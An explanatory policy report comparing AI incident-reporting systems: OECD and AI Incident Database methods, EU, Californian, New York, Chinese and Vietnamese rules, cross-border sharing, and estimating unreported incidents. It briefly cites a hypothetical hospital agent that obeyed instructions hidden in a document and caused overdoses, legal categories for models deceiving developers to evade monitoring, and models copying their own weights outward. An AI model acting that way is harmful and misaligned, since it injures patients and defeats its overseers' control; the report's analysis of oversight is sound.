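The official could complete every mandatory field without a developer's help, since the remaining one is only for the name of whoever is submitting the report. This is a strength of the format, because a first report doesn't have to wait for the investigation. Most of the information missing on the first day concerns the extent of the damage, which the victim's own investigators can work out, and how the AI system behaved, which usually only the developer can explain.

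The official can't ask the developer for its logs without knowing who the developer is. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have no logs of the attack, so some fields might stay empty permanently. Other countries may have suffered attacks with the same tool, and their reports would have the same empty fields. A country could reduce the problem by requiring each report to name the system or say "unknown", and asking for an update once someone identifies it. Other agencies would then at least know what information to look for.

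### How the OECD Monitor makes a record

The Canadian record came from news reports, and no official had to submit a form. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process the OECD introduced in November 2024.

1. Collection: Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The Monitor takes the events that have AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car", which come to about 1,000 a day.
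2. Filtering: A small language model, GPT-4o mini, looks at a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. Checking: The models repeat this classification on the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard. If none describes an incident or a hazard, the event drops out.
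4. Description: Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen according to each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. Grouping: The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the event becomes a new record.

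The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. The OECD has probably changed some of it since writing this description, because recent records include extra categories, such as "complementary information" for updates and responses to past events.

By December 1, 2026, the Monitor had about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The count is a poor measure of how much harm AI has caused, because it combines actual harm with speculation. Records from that day include the Canadian breach, a lawsuit over an AI chatbot that allegedly produced sexual images of children, a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices might collapse, and a plan to launch an AI data centre into orbit. The Monitor labels the last two as hazards, which is defensible under the OECD's broad definition. Measuring harm requires at least separating the incidents from the hazards.

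The Canadian breach also shows how grouping can go wrong. It has its own record, but it also appears to be in a second one, combined with a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network. The two events have little in common except AI and hacking. The second record lists the country as the United Kingdom, so a search for Canadian incidents could miss it. The explanation of its label covers only the test, and treats a break-in to a simulated network as actual harm. This single error does not show how often such errors happen, but a person comparing the two stories would probably have kept them apart.

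According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the model that detected incidents before November 2024 had a precision of 89 percent, meaning that 89 percent of the test examples it flagged were real incidents. Its recall was 90 percent, meaning that it found 90 percent of the incidents in the test. It was much worse at identifying the type of harm, with a score of 57 percent. The description of the current method contains no comparable figures. It also gives the Monitor's daily output as about 10 incidents or hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another, and does not explain the difference.

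The older method also defined incidents more broadly, to include potential harm, and called an event with actual harm an "accident". The OECD has been reclassifying the older records to make them consistent. Until it finishes, a change in the numbers around November 2024 could come from the new method rather than a real change in incidents.

The OECD acknowledges several other limits. It does not independently verify the news stories, and it warns that records may contain errors and omissions. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the incidents in the media and academic publications as probably only a small subset of the total. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to get a separate record. The models write the summary when they first add an event, so a record may not include what investigators discover weeks later, such as the name of the AI system in the Canadian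 breach.

Trends in the Monitor should be read with the same caution. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the OECD's system, reported that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of all AI news events. This suggests that much of the increase comes from growth in AI news overall. The stable share does not prove that AI is becoming safer or more dangerous, because journalists choose what to cover. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the reports into 14 themes such as child safety and cyberattacks, therefore presents its results as changes in media coverage.

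When the OECD launched the Monitor, it planned to make it a global tool for pooling standardised incident information from many sources. According to the later description of the method, a system for open submissions based on the 29 criteria was still under development. The OECD also wants to add court rulings and supervisory authorities' decisions. These would be valuable because courts and regulators can sometimes obtain technical records that journalists cannot.

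### The AI Incident Database and the missing federation

The AI Incident Database relies more on people. They submit reports, which editors review before adding them to the database. It includes near misses as well as actual harm. The editors then classify incidents using more detailed schemes than the OECD's. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has 70 criteria for describing harm, and another has 18 for a system's goals, its methods and the causes of its failure. The database's founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, and later continued through the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs it now.

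Human review should prevent some of the Monitor's stranger results, but it takes time, and a large increase in reports could overwhelm the editors. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* therefore describes a tool that uses language models to help analyze reports. The tool could also reclassify old collections of reports under a new scheme, so that researchers could compare previously incompatible data.

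This weakens one argument for agreeing on a format in advance. Perset and colleagues called for early agreement because aligning national systems afterwards would be costly and inefficient. If a language model can sort thousands of old reports into new categories, aligning them later would cost less. But a model can't recover facts that were never recorded, such as which version of an agent a hospital was using. Countries could therefore leave some categories until later, but they need to agree soon on which facts to collect.

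McGregor hoped the database would be part of a federation, a network in which companies and governments would each collect their own incident data and make it available to the other members. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he wrote that this had not happened as he had hoped and tried to explain why.

His explanation for companies is that they fear lawsuits. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits were pending. Companies collect related information, such as complaints and bug reports, but tend not to describe it as a record of harm.

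McGregor thinks the obstacle for governments is political. Governments have long coordinated the sharing of information about software vulnerabilities, for example through the CVE system, a public catalogue of known weaknesses. Most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. But a government that collects reports of harm may be collecting evidence against powerful companies. The United States collects such reports about drugs and air accidents, so liability cannot be the whole explanation. McGregor adds that software has no similar tradition of reporting harm, and that even the American consumer safety agency's power to collect and publish data on dangerous products is still contested.

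McGregor recommends that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability, and that governments begin with AI security incidents. A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 9333, would define terms for AI incidents and work towards federal reporting, starting with voluntary reporting. McGregor expects the bill's terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

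This account comes from one well-informed participant, who also runs a database that would benefit from more data. It fits what other experts have said about blame and disclosure, but his advice to companies would not create the federation he wanted. If a developer fixes its own product and keeps the incident file with its lawyers, its customers are safer, but other developers and foreign governments learn nothing. Starting with security incidents is more promising for sharing, though it would leave out many accidents. The hospital's overdoses would probably qualify as a security incident because someone hid an instruction in a document, but they probably would not if the agent had misread a decimal point.

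ETSI, a European standards organisation, provides a technical basis for a federation in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), which describes a decentralised directory of incident information. Each participant publishes a short entry giving the name, type, address, contact and access conditions of what it holds, and keeps control of its data. ETSI also found a basic split between the needs of AI safety and AI security, and planned a separate format for security. The directory would help agencies find one another's reports, but it would not give companies worried about lawsuits a new reason to write them.

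### Who has adopted the format

No national law yet appears to require reports in the OECD's 29-criterion format. The European Union has come closest. In its September 2025 draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission aimed to align incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible". But the Commission has two reporting forms of its own, and neither simply copies the OECD's. The form for high-risk systems has five sections, according to *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure. The Commission published the other form, for the most capable general-purpose models, in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

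The OECD and EU definitions are more alike than their reporting forms, partly because Perset and Aranda modelled the OECD's definition of a serious incident on the draft AI Act. Their definition also includes harm to communities, which the Act's does not mention. An agency could convert most reports of serious incidents from one system to the other without much trouble, but would have to examine some individually.

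Standards bodies have gone further than governments. The second part of ETSI's specification, also from March 2026, is a format for incident reports based on the OECD's structure. In spring 2025, the OECD asked a joint committee of ISO and IEC to turn its framework into an international standard. Garris describes a working draft with 36 data elements, which the drafters intend to keep compatible with the OECD's original 29, and gives a target date of October 2027. The draft covers what a report should contain, but not which incidents must be reported, by whom, or to whom.

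## How incident reports reach governments

The draft ISO standard leaves lawmakers to decide who must report an AI incident, how quickly and to whom, and few have done so. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but most of them will not apply until December 2027. California already requires developers of the most powerful models to report incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The US federal government has no general reporting requirement, and China's AI rules mainly require reports about illegal content. Most of these laws also limit what the receiving office may do with a report, which affects whether foreign governments learn of the incident.

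### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is the company that sells a system or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure, and those that are part of regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act applies to providers wherever they are based. If the hospital with the eleven overdoses were in Portugal, a Californian supplier would have the same duty as a Portuguese one.

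The Act defines a serious incident much as the OECD does, but it leaves out harm to communities and covers rights violations only when they breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, also sets a maximum of 15 days in most cases, ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. These periods start when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a slow investigation doesn't extend them. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

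After that, the information passes through several offices.

1. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, in the member state where the incident occurred.
2. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, that authority informs the national bodies that protect them.
3. Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority takes appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall.
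4. National authorities immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. They do this under the EU's existing procedure for dangerous products, which also lets the Commission alert other member states.

Meanwhile, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Otherwise, a developer could quickly replace the faulty model and leave investigators unable to test it.

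Under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer such as a hospital takes over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Freshfields adds that if nobody knows exactly where an incident happened, the report goes to the country where the deployer has its business. This rule is sensible for software, since an agent in a data centre can cause harm in a place that is hard to identify. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by August 2, 2025, but the draft appeared only on September 26, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

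Reports of the Portuguese hospital's overdoses might still never enter this system. If the agent is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries are reported to medical device regulators under an older EU law. Those regulators know how to investigate harm to patients, but they may not record which AI model the device contained.

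The agent might also not be high-risk. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a system is not a safety component if its only purpose is user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. The provider decides the system's intended purpose, so a provider that described the agent as a way to save pharmacists time could have no duty to report under Article 73, unless the agent was high-risk for another reason.

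Article 73 is also limited by location, because it directs reports to the member state where the incident occurred. If the overdoses happened in Morocco, the article would apparently designate no authority for the provider to notify, even if the provider sold the same agent in Portugal. Patients in the EU would be exposed to a fault that had already injured people elsewhere, and their regulators would have to learn of it some other way.

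### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide named after the law, explains that it delayed the obligations for sensitive uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. The obligations for sensitive uses now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2028.

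Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty starts when the rules for those systems take effect. Until then, Article 73 does not require a company to tell anyone that its hiring software discriminates against thousands of people, although other laws may.

Lawmakers gave two reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The second is a fair reason to delay reporting, because a report is of little use to a country that has not yet chosen an authority to read it. The first is weaker, since a company does not need a finished standard to tell a regulator that its product has injured someone. Lawmakers could have kept the reporting duty on its original date wherever an authority was ready.

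### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The Omnibus did not postpone the separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this duty has applied since August 2, 2025. It covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful or widespread enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

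According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. Unlike Article 73, this wording does not mention where the incident occurred, so it could arguably cover an overdose outside the EU.

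A voluntary Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into numbers. A company that signs it promises to send a first report within a set time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights to an outside computer
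- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The five-day limit is the most unusual of these. Someone who steals a model's weights may not harm anyone for months, and the developer would probably never find out about the harm. The Code requires the developer to report the theft itself, so governments could learn of it while there is still time to act.

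According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, a signatory has to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It has to keep its records for at least five years. It also has to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. This should help when a developer cannot see the harm its model causes, because a user such as a hospital would at least know whom to contact. However, in documents up to October 2025, the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though a company can have an internal procedure that it doesn't publish.

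The Code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55, but without the Code's deadlines they have more room to argue about what counts as undue delay. The law gives them a reason to sign by accepting adherence to the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has also tried to make companies less afraid of reporting. When it published the form for these incidents, it made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a company about the Commission, but a patient's lawyer could still try to obtain the facts in the report.

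The AI Office can also hear from companies that build products on someone else's model. They can complain to the Commission if they think the model's developer has broken the rules, including the duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* explains how to do this. A software firm that supplied the hospital's agent could use this channel if the developer ignored its messages about the hidden text.

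Some reports about high-risk systems will also go directly to the AI Office when the reporting duty begins. The Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* notes that the Omnibus made the Office solely responsible for certain systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

One incident can therefore produce two reports. If a Portuguese firm built the hospital's agent on an American model, the firm would report to the Portuguese regulator, and the model's developer would report to the AI Office. Since the regulator must notify the Commission, both reports should end up in the same institution. Hardly any other public body has this chance to connect what the hospital saw with what the developer knows, but the Commission's staff would still have to notice that the two reports describe the same event.

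### California, New York and the federal route

California's interest in reporting began with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that even perfectly designed safety rules cannot prevent every serious harm, so the state needs to learn what happens after companies release their models. They thought existing regulators could deal with many of the problems the state found.

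The law that followed, SB 53, is much narrower. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

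Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Gomez and colleagues put the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. The fourth kind is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which the developer must report even if nobody is hurt. This happens inside the company, so outsiders would probably not find out about it without a duty to report.

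Eleven overdoses are well below 50, so California would learn of them only if a model that obeys hidden text counts as out of control. That seems doubtful, because the agent followed instructions in the text. SB 53 does give the state some information about hazards. By default, the largest developers must send the Office a summary every three months of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

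New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that operates in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline, so New York may often be the first American government to learn of an incident.

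The United States has no federal system for reporting AI incidents, although a hospital could report a faulty medical device to the Food and Drug Administration. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society for a national database with two tiers. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could choose to report near misses and operational failures.

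Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. This is fairly close to Jeanmarie's compulsory tier, so the two disagree more about the consequences of reporting than about what to report. Thierer warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, and that a proposal with this effect would face "stiff odds". Jeanmarie replied that a company that took part in safety monitoring and learned from it would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. This argument works well for companies that fix the faults they find, but a company that reported a fault and did not fix it would have created evidence of its own negligence.

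The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for the government to add AI incidents to existing incident response plans. This could help agencies respond to incidents they know about, but the plan doesn't require companies to report any.

Voluntary promises fill a small part of the gap. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to telling a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google DeepMind's policy says the company aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Both promises, collected by the Future of Life Institute, concern what a model can do, so neither would lead to a report about an overdose. Companies can also rewrite these policies at any time.

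### China and other countries

China introduced reporting duties for generative AI earlier than most countries, but mainly to control unlawful content and misuse. Article 14 of its 2023 rules on generative AI requires providers that find unlawful content to remove it, adjust the model where necessary and report to the authorities. They must also report users who misuse the service. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, require companies to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and make a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and other departments. The Future of Life Institute notes that the generative AI rules do not directly address catastrophic or frontier safety events. If an AI agent gave patients the wrong dose but produced no illegal content, the provider would probably not have to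 report it under either set of rules.

An AI incident might fall under China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which have applied since November 2025. They give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the provincial internet regulator, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Both deadlines are far shorter than any in the EU or American AI laws. An attack that used hidden text to corrupt a hospital's records could plausibly qualify, but an AI model's error of judgement probably would not.

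Some Chinese developers have closer links with the authorities than the rules require. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats. This is self-reported, but no American company in the comparison is recorded as describing anything similar.

Vietnam has one of the few general reporting duties outside these jurisdictions. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence has applied since March 2026 and covers many kinds of AI system, not only frontier models. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record the incident and promptly report it. The duty on deployers is valuable because Vietnam imports most of its AI, and the authorities can reach a local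 deployer, such as a hospital, much more easily than a foreign developer.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the science ministry the results of their risk management. The ministry can see from these results whether a company is prepared, but the Act doesn't require developers to notify it of each incident as it happens.

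### The duties compared

The table lists the main duties. Its last column covers only each law's provisions on foreign authorities, and officials may have other powers.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Sharing with foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems; then the Commission | No | Warnings allowed; confidential details only under a confidentiality arrangement |
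| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident with a model that has systemic risk; under the Code, also a serious security breach | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Only as supporting data in a report of a serious incident | Same as Article 73 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Only deception of the developer | Names state bodies and the US federal government, not foreign ones |
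| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California | Probably as in California |
| China, generative AI and deep synthesis rules | Illegal or harmful content; misuse by users | "Timely" for deep synthesis; no number of days | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | No | No provision |
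| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Serious incident | Promptly | Competent state authority | No | No specific route for incident reports |

The triggers have critics, who think that requiring harm first means that many warnings come too late.

### When a report may go abroad

Once an office has a report, confidentiality rules determine how much of it the office can share abroad. In the EU, these rules are in Article 78 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, they protect trade secrets and other business information, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified material. Almost everything a developer knows about why its model failed could fall into one of these categories.

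The article, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has two relevant exceptions. Paragraph 4 leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only when necessary and under an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees confidentiality.

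In the case of the hospital's agent, Portugal could therefore probably tell Morocco that a named product had misread documents and caused overdoses, and advise hospitals to turn it off. It could not send the developer's logs or an analysis of how the model worked unless the two countries had an arrangement. Many of the countries that most need technical help, because they have no AI institute, probably have no such arrangement. They would be wise to negotiate one before an incident rather than while patients are in danger. Paragraph 4 also protects existing rights and duties to warn but creates no new ones, so a Portuguese official who sent Morocco nothing would not have broken Article 78.

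A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it in confidence to a regulator. Publication can expose a company to copying or attack, the post argues, whereas a regulator has strict legal duties to protect what it receives. The distinction is sound, and it supports giving regulators more information than the public gets. The criticism is less convincing for exchanges between governments, because Article 78(5) is specifically a rule for confidential disclosure to other regulators. However, that rule depends on agreements that have yet to be made.

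Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The public cannot obtain the reports through the state's public records law. The list of recipients does not include foreign governments, so the most obvious route for a warning from California to a country such as Kenya is through the federal government, which SB 53 does not require to pass anything on. From 2027, the Office will also publish an anonymized yearly summary. Kenya could read it, but perhaps a year after the incident, and the summary would not name the model.

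This is a serious weakness, because many of the leading frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The legislature could reduce it by allowing the Office to send foreign authorities a short safety warning that leaves out the developer's secrets. Warning that a product is dangerous is not really diplomacy, but if some object that foreign relations are a federal matter, the state could also ask a federal agency to send the warning.

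China's AI rules do not mention foreign authorities either. The country's data security law requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies, so a Chinese developer that wanted to help a foreign investigation might have to ask its own government first. The government can share what it likes, so whether information reaches other countries depends more on politics than on the rules.

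### How many countries have working arrangements

The most systematic comparison of national arrangements is the November 2026 assessment of 24 countries by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Six countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Fourteen had them for taking part in international bodies and standards work, so joining an organisation seems easier than exchanging information through one.

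The World Internet Conference, which published the assessment, is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event run by China's internet regulator. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the Conference's own staff. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. China is one of the 24 countries assessed, so the researchers were partly judging their own government. The team avoided some of the usual problems by publishing its criteria and not ranking the countries overall.

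Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each one, from S (highest) to D. Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements". Laws had to be in place by August 31, 2026, while records of activity could date from January 2024 onwards. Rules had to mention AI specifically. EU law counted for France, Germany and Italy, and state or provincial law could also count.

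The criteria require less than the names of the indicators suggest. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report, and a published record of having received or handled at least one specific incident. It does not need to cover near misses, and can reach even tier S without them if officials have responded to incidents in public databases. The six countries therefore have working incident reporting by this standard, but some may have no system for near misses.

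Tier A for cross-border notification requires a country to have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either to have an information-sharing agreement that covers AI or to have issued a joint notice or guidance with a foreign institution. A country could therefore qualify by joining one exercise and signing one joint guidance document, even if it had never warned another country about an incident. A country that exchanged warnings every week but had never joined such an exercise could not get above tier B.

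Public documents also reveal little about confidential systems. A reporting channel that keeps its cases secret, as the law often requires, could receive dozens of reports and still lack the published record needed for tier A. Security agencies are even less likely to publish what they tell their allies. The researchers acknowledge that finding no evidence does not mean that no arrangement exists, and that countries differ in how much they disclose. Excluding general cybersecurity rules probably lowers the count further, since a regulator may well handle an attack on an AI system under those rules.

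Other choices probably raise the count. The team selected countries partly because they publish enough information to assess, and 13 of the 24 are high-income countries, which were better prepared overall. The team warns against applying the results to countries outside the sample, which includes only three lower-middle-income or low-income countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The figures of six and seven are best treated as rough counts of visible arrangements, and they don't show whether a country would actually contact its neighbour after an incident.

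## Judging risk from incomplete evidence

An official who receives a report about the eleven overdoses has to decide what to do before anyone knows all the facts. Four things may be uncertain: whether the overdoses happened as described, whether the AI agent caused them, how many similar cases nobody has reported, and whether a weakness that testers found in the model would hurt patients in ordinary use. It helps to consider these separately, because evidence that settles one may not help settle the others. For example, the developer's logs could show that the agent changed the doses, but not how many other hospitals have had the same problem without reporting it.

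### Whether the event happened

The AI Incident Database accepts incidents without proof of harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that the database's definition of an incident covers "alleged" harm, and that editors attach several reports to each incident, partly because people often disagree about a fair description. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used a copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, an average of nearly five reports per incident. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. In one headline, 54 workers received treatment, and in another, 24 went to hospital. Both could be true, but people who read only one headline would judge the harm differently depending on which one they read.

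Five articles that repeat the same press release amount to a single source. The number of reports is also a poor guide to certainty because damaging or sensational incidents attract more coverage. Neither the database nor the OECD's Monitor, which doesn't verify news stories, can do much to correct these problems. Regulators can do more because they can demand records from the company.

Even a regulator will not always find out what happened. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that a system's logs may record too little, or that somebody may destroy or corrupt them. It can also be hard to tell when harm began or ended. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions,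 or when the harm ended, since many of the families' children went into foster care. When harm is intangible, such as damage to people's rights, it can be difficult to tell whether it occurred or was only possible.

### Whether AI caused it

Saying that the agent caused the overdoses means that the patients would have received the right doses without it, and nobody can rerun the day to check. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some doubt about causes to remain however good the reporting is. They note that aviation and cybersecurity collect reports despite similar doubt.

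The main record in the AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated". The database records confidence in its Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies a system's purpose, techniques and failures. An annotator labels each entry "known" or "potential", saves supporting passages and explains the reasoning. Other experts can later upgrade or downgrade the label, much as nuclear agencies revise their severity ratings.

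In the hospital's case, an annotator might first record two potential causes, the hidden instruction and the agent's excessive permissions. If the developer's logs showed that the agent read the instruction just before it changed the doses, the annotator would relabel the instruction as a known cause. Researchers can also use the labels to give a range instead of a single figure. If hidden instructions were a known cause of 12 incidents and a potential cause of another 30, the true number would probably be between 12 and 42.

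Labeling a guess "potential" is a modest improvement on treating it as a fact, because "potential" could mean a 90 percent chance or a 5 percent chance. The labels describe the system and its failure, so they don't show whether the event took place. The taxonomy also fits deepfakes poorly, because a program that produces a convincing fake has not failed technically. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

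Confidence about what caused an incident matters more when it determines who is told. Gomez and colleagues made it the first test in their criteria for international escalation, using levels of confidence instead of a yes or no. The test worked well for single events such as a cyberattack, but badly for psychological harm from long use of chatbots, because nobody could say whether a particular conversation had caused the harm. Their solution was to group related cases and assess the harm as a whole. The EU's lower threshold for high-risk systems, a reasonably likely causal link, seems right for a first report.

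### How many incidents go unseen

The OECD acknowledges that most incidents never reach its Monitor, and the AI Incident Database's entry in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* also acknowledges missing cases, but neither estimates how many there are.

The usual response is to collect more evidence. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, has developers search for incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed adding a second tier to the database for "issues", its term for hazards, which had been accumulating in the editors' queue. These measures find more cases but don't show how many are still missing.

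Statisticians have a way to estimate that from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. One list has 200 AI incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear on both. The first list therefore caught 60 of the 150 incidents on the second, or 40 percent. If it caught 40 percent of all incidents too, the total is 200 divided by 0.4, which is 500. The general formula gives the same answer:

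estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 would be missing from both.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the same news break this assumption. A fatal crash involving a famous company will probably appear on both, while a wrong dose in a provincial hospital will probably appear on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were 1,000 incidents, two independent lists of these sizes would share about 30. If shared news sources doubled the overlap to 60, the formula would give an estimate of only 500. The calculation also leaves out incidents that no journalist heard about, because they have no chance of appearing on either list.

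The estimate can also be too high. If the two lists describe the same accident so differently that nobody matches the entries, the measured overlap is too small. Editors of the AI Incident Database match new reports to incidents by hand, and Russo and colleagues built a tool that ranks the most likely matches for them. Matching is harder between databases that count incidents differently.

Better lists of incidents would help more than better formulas. Comparing a hospital regulator's injury reports with a developer's customer complaints would reveal more than comparing two collections of news, because the reports and complaints come from different people with different reasons to write. The two lists would not be fully independent, since a severe injury is more likely to prompt both a report and a complaint. The estimate would still be useful as a probable minimum if the reports and complaints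 were matched correctly.

### From a test result to harm outside the test

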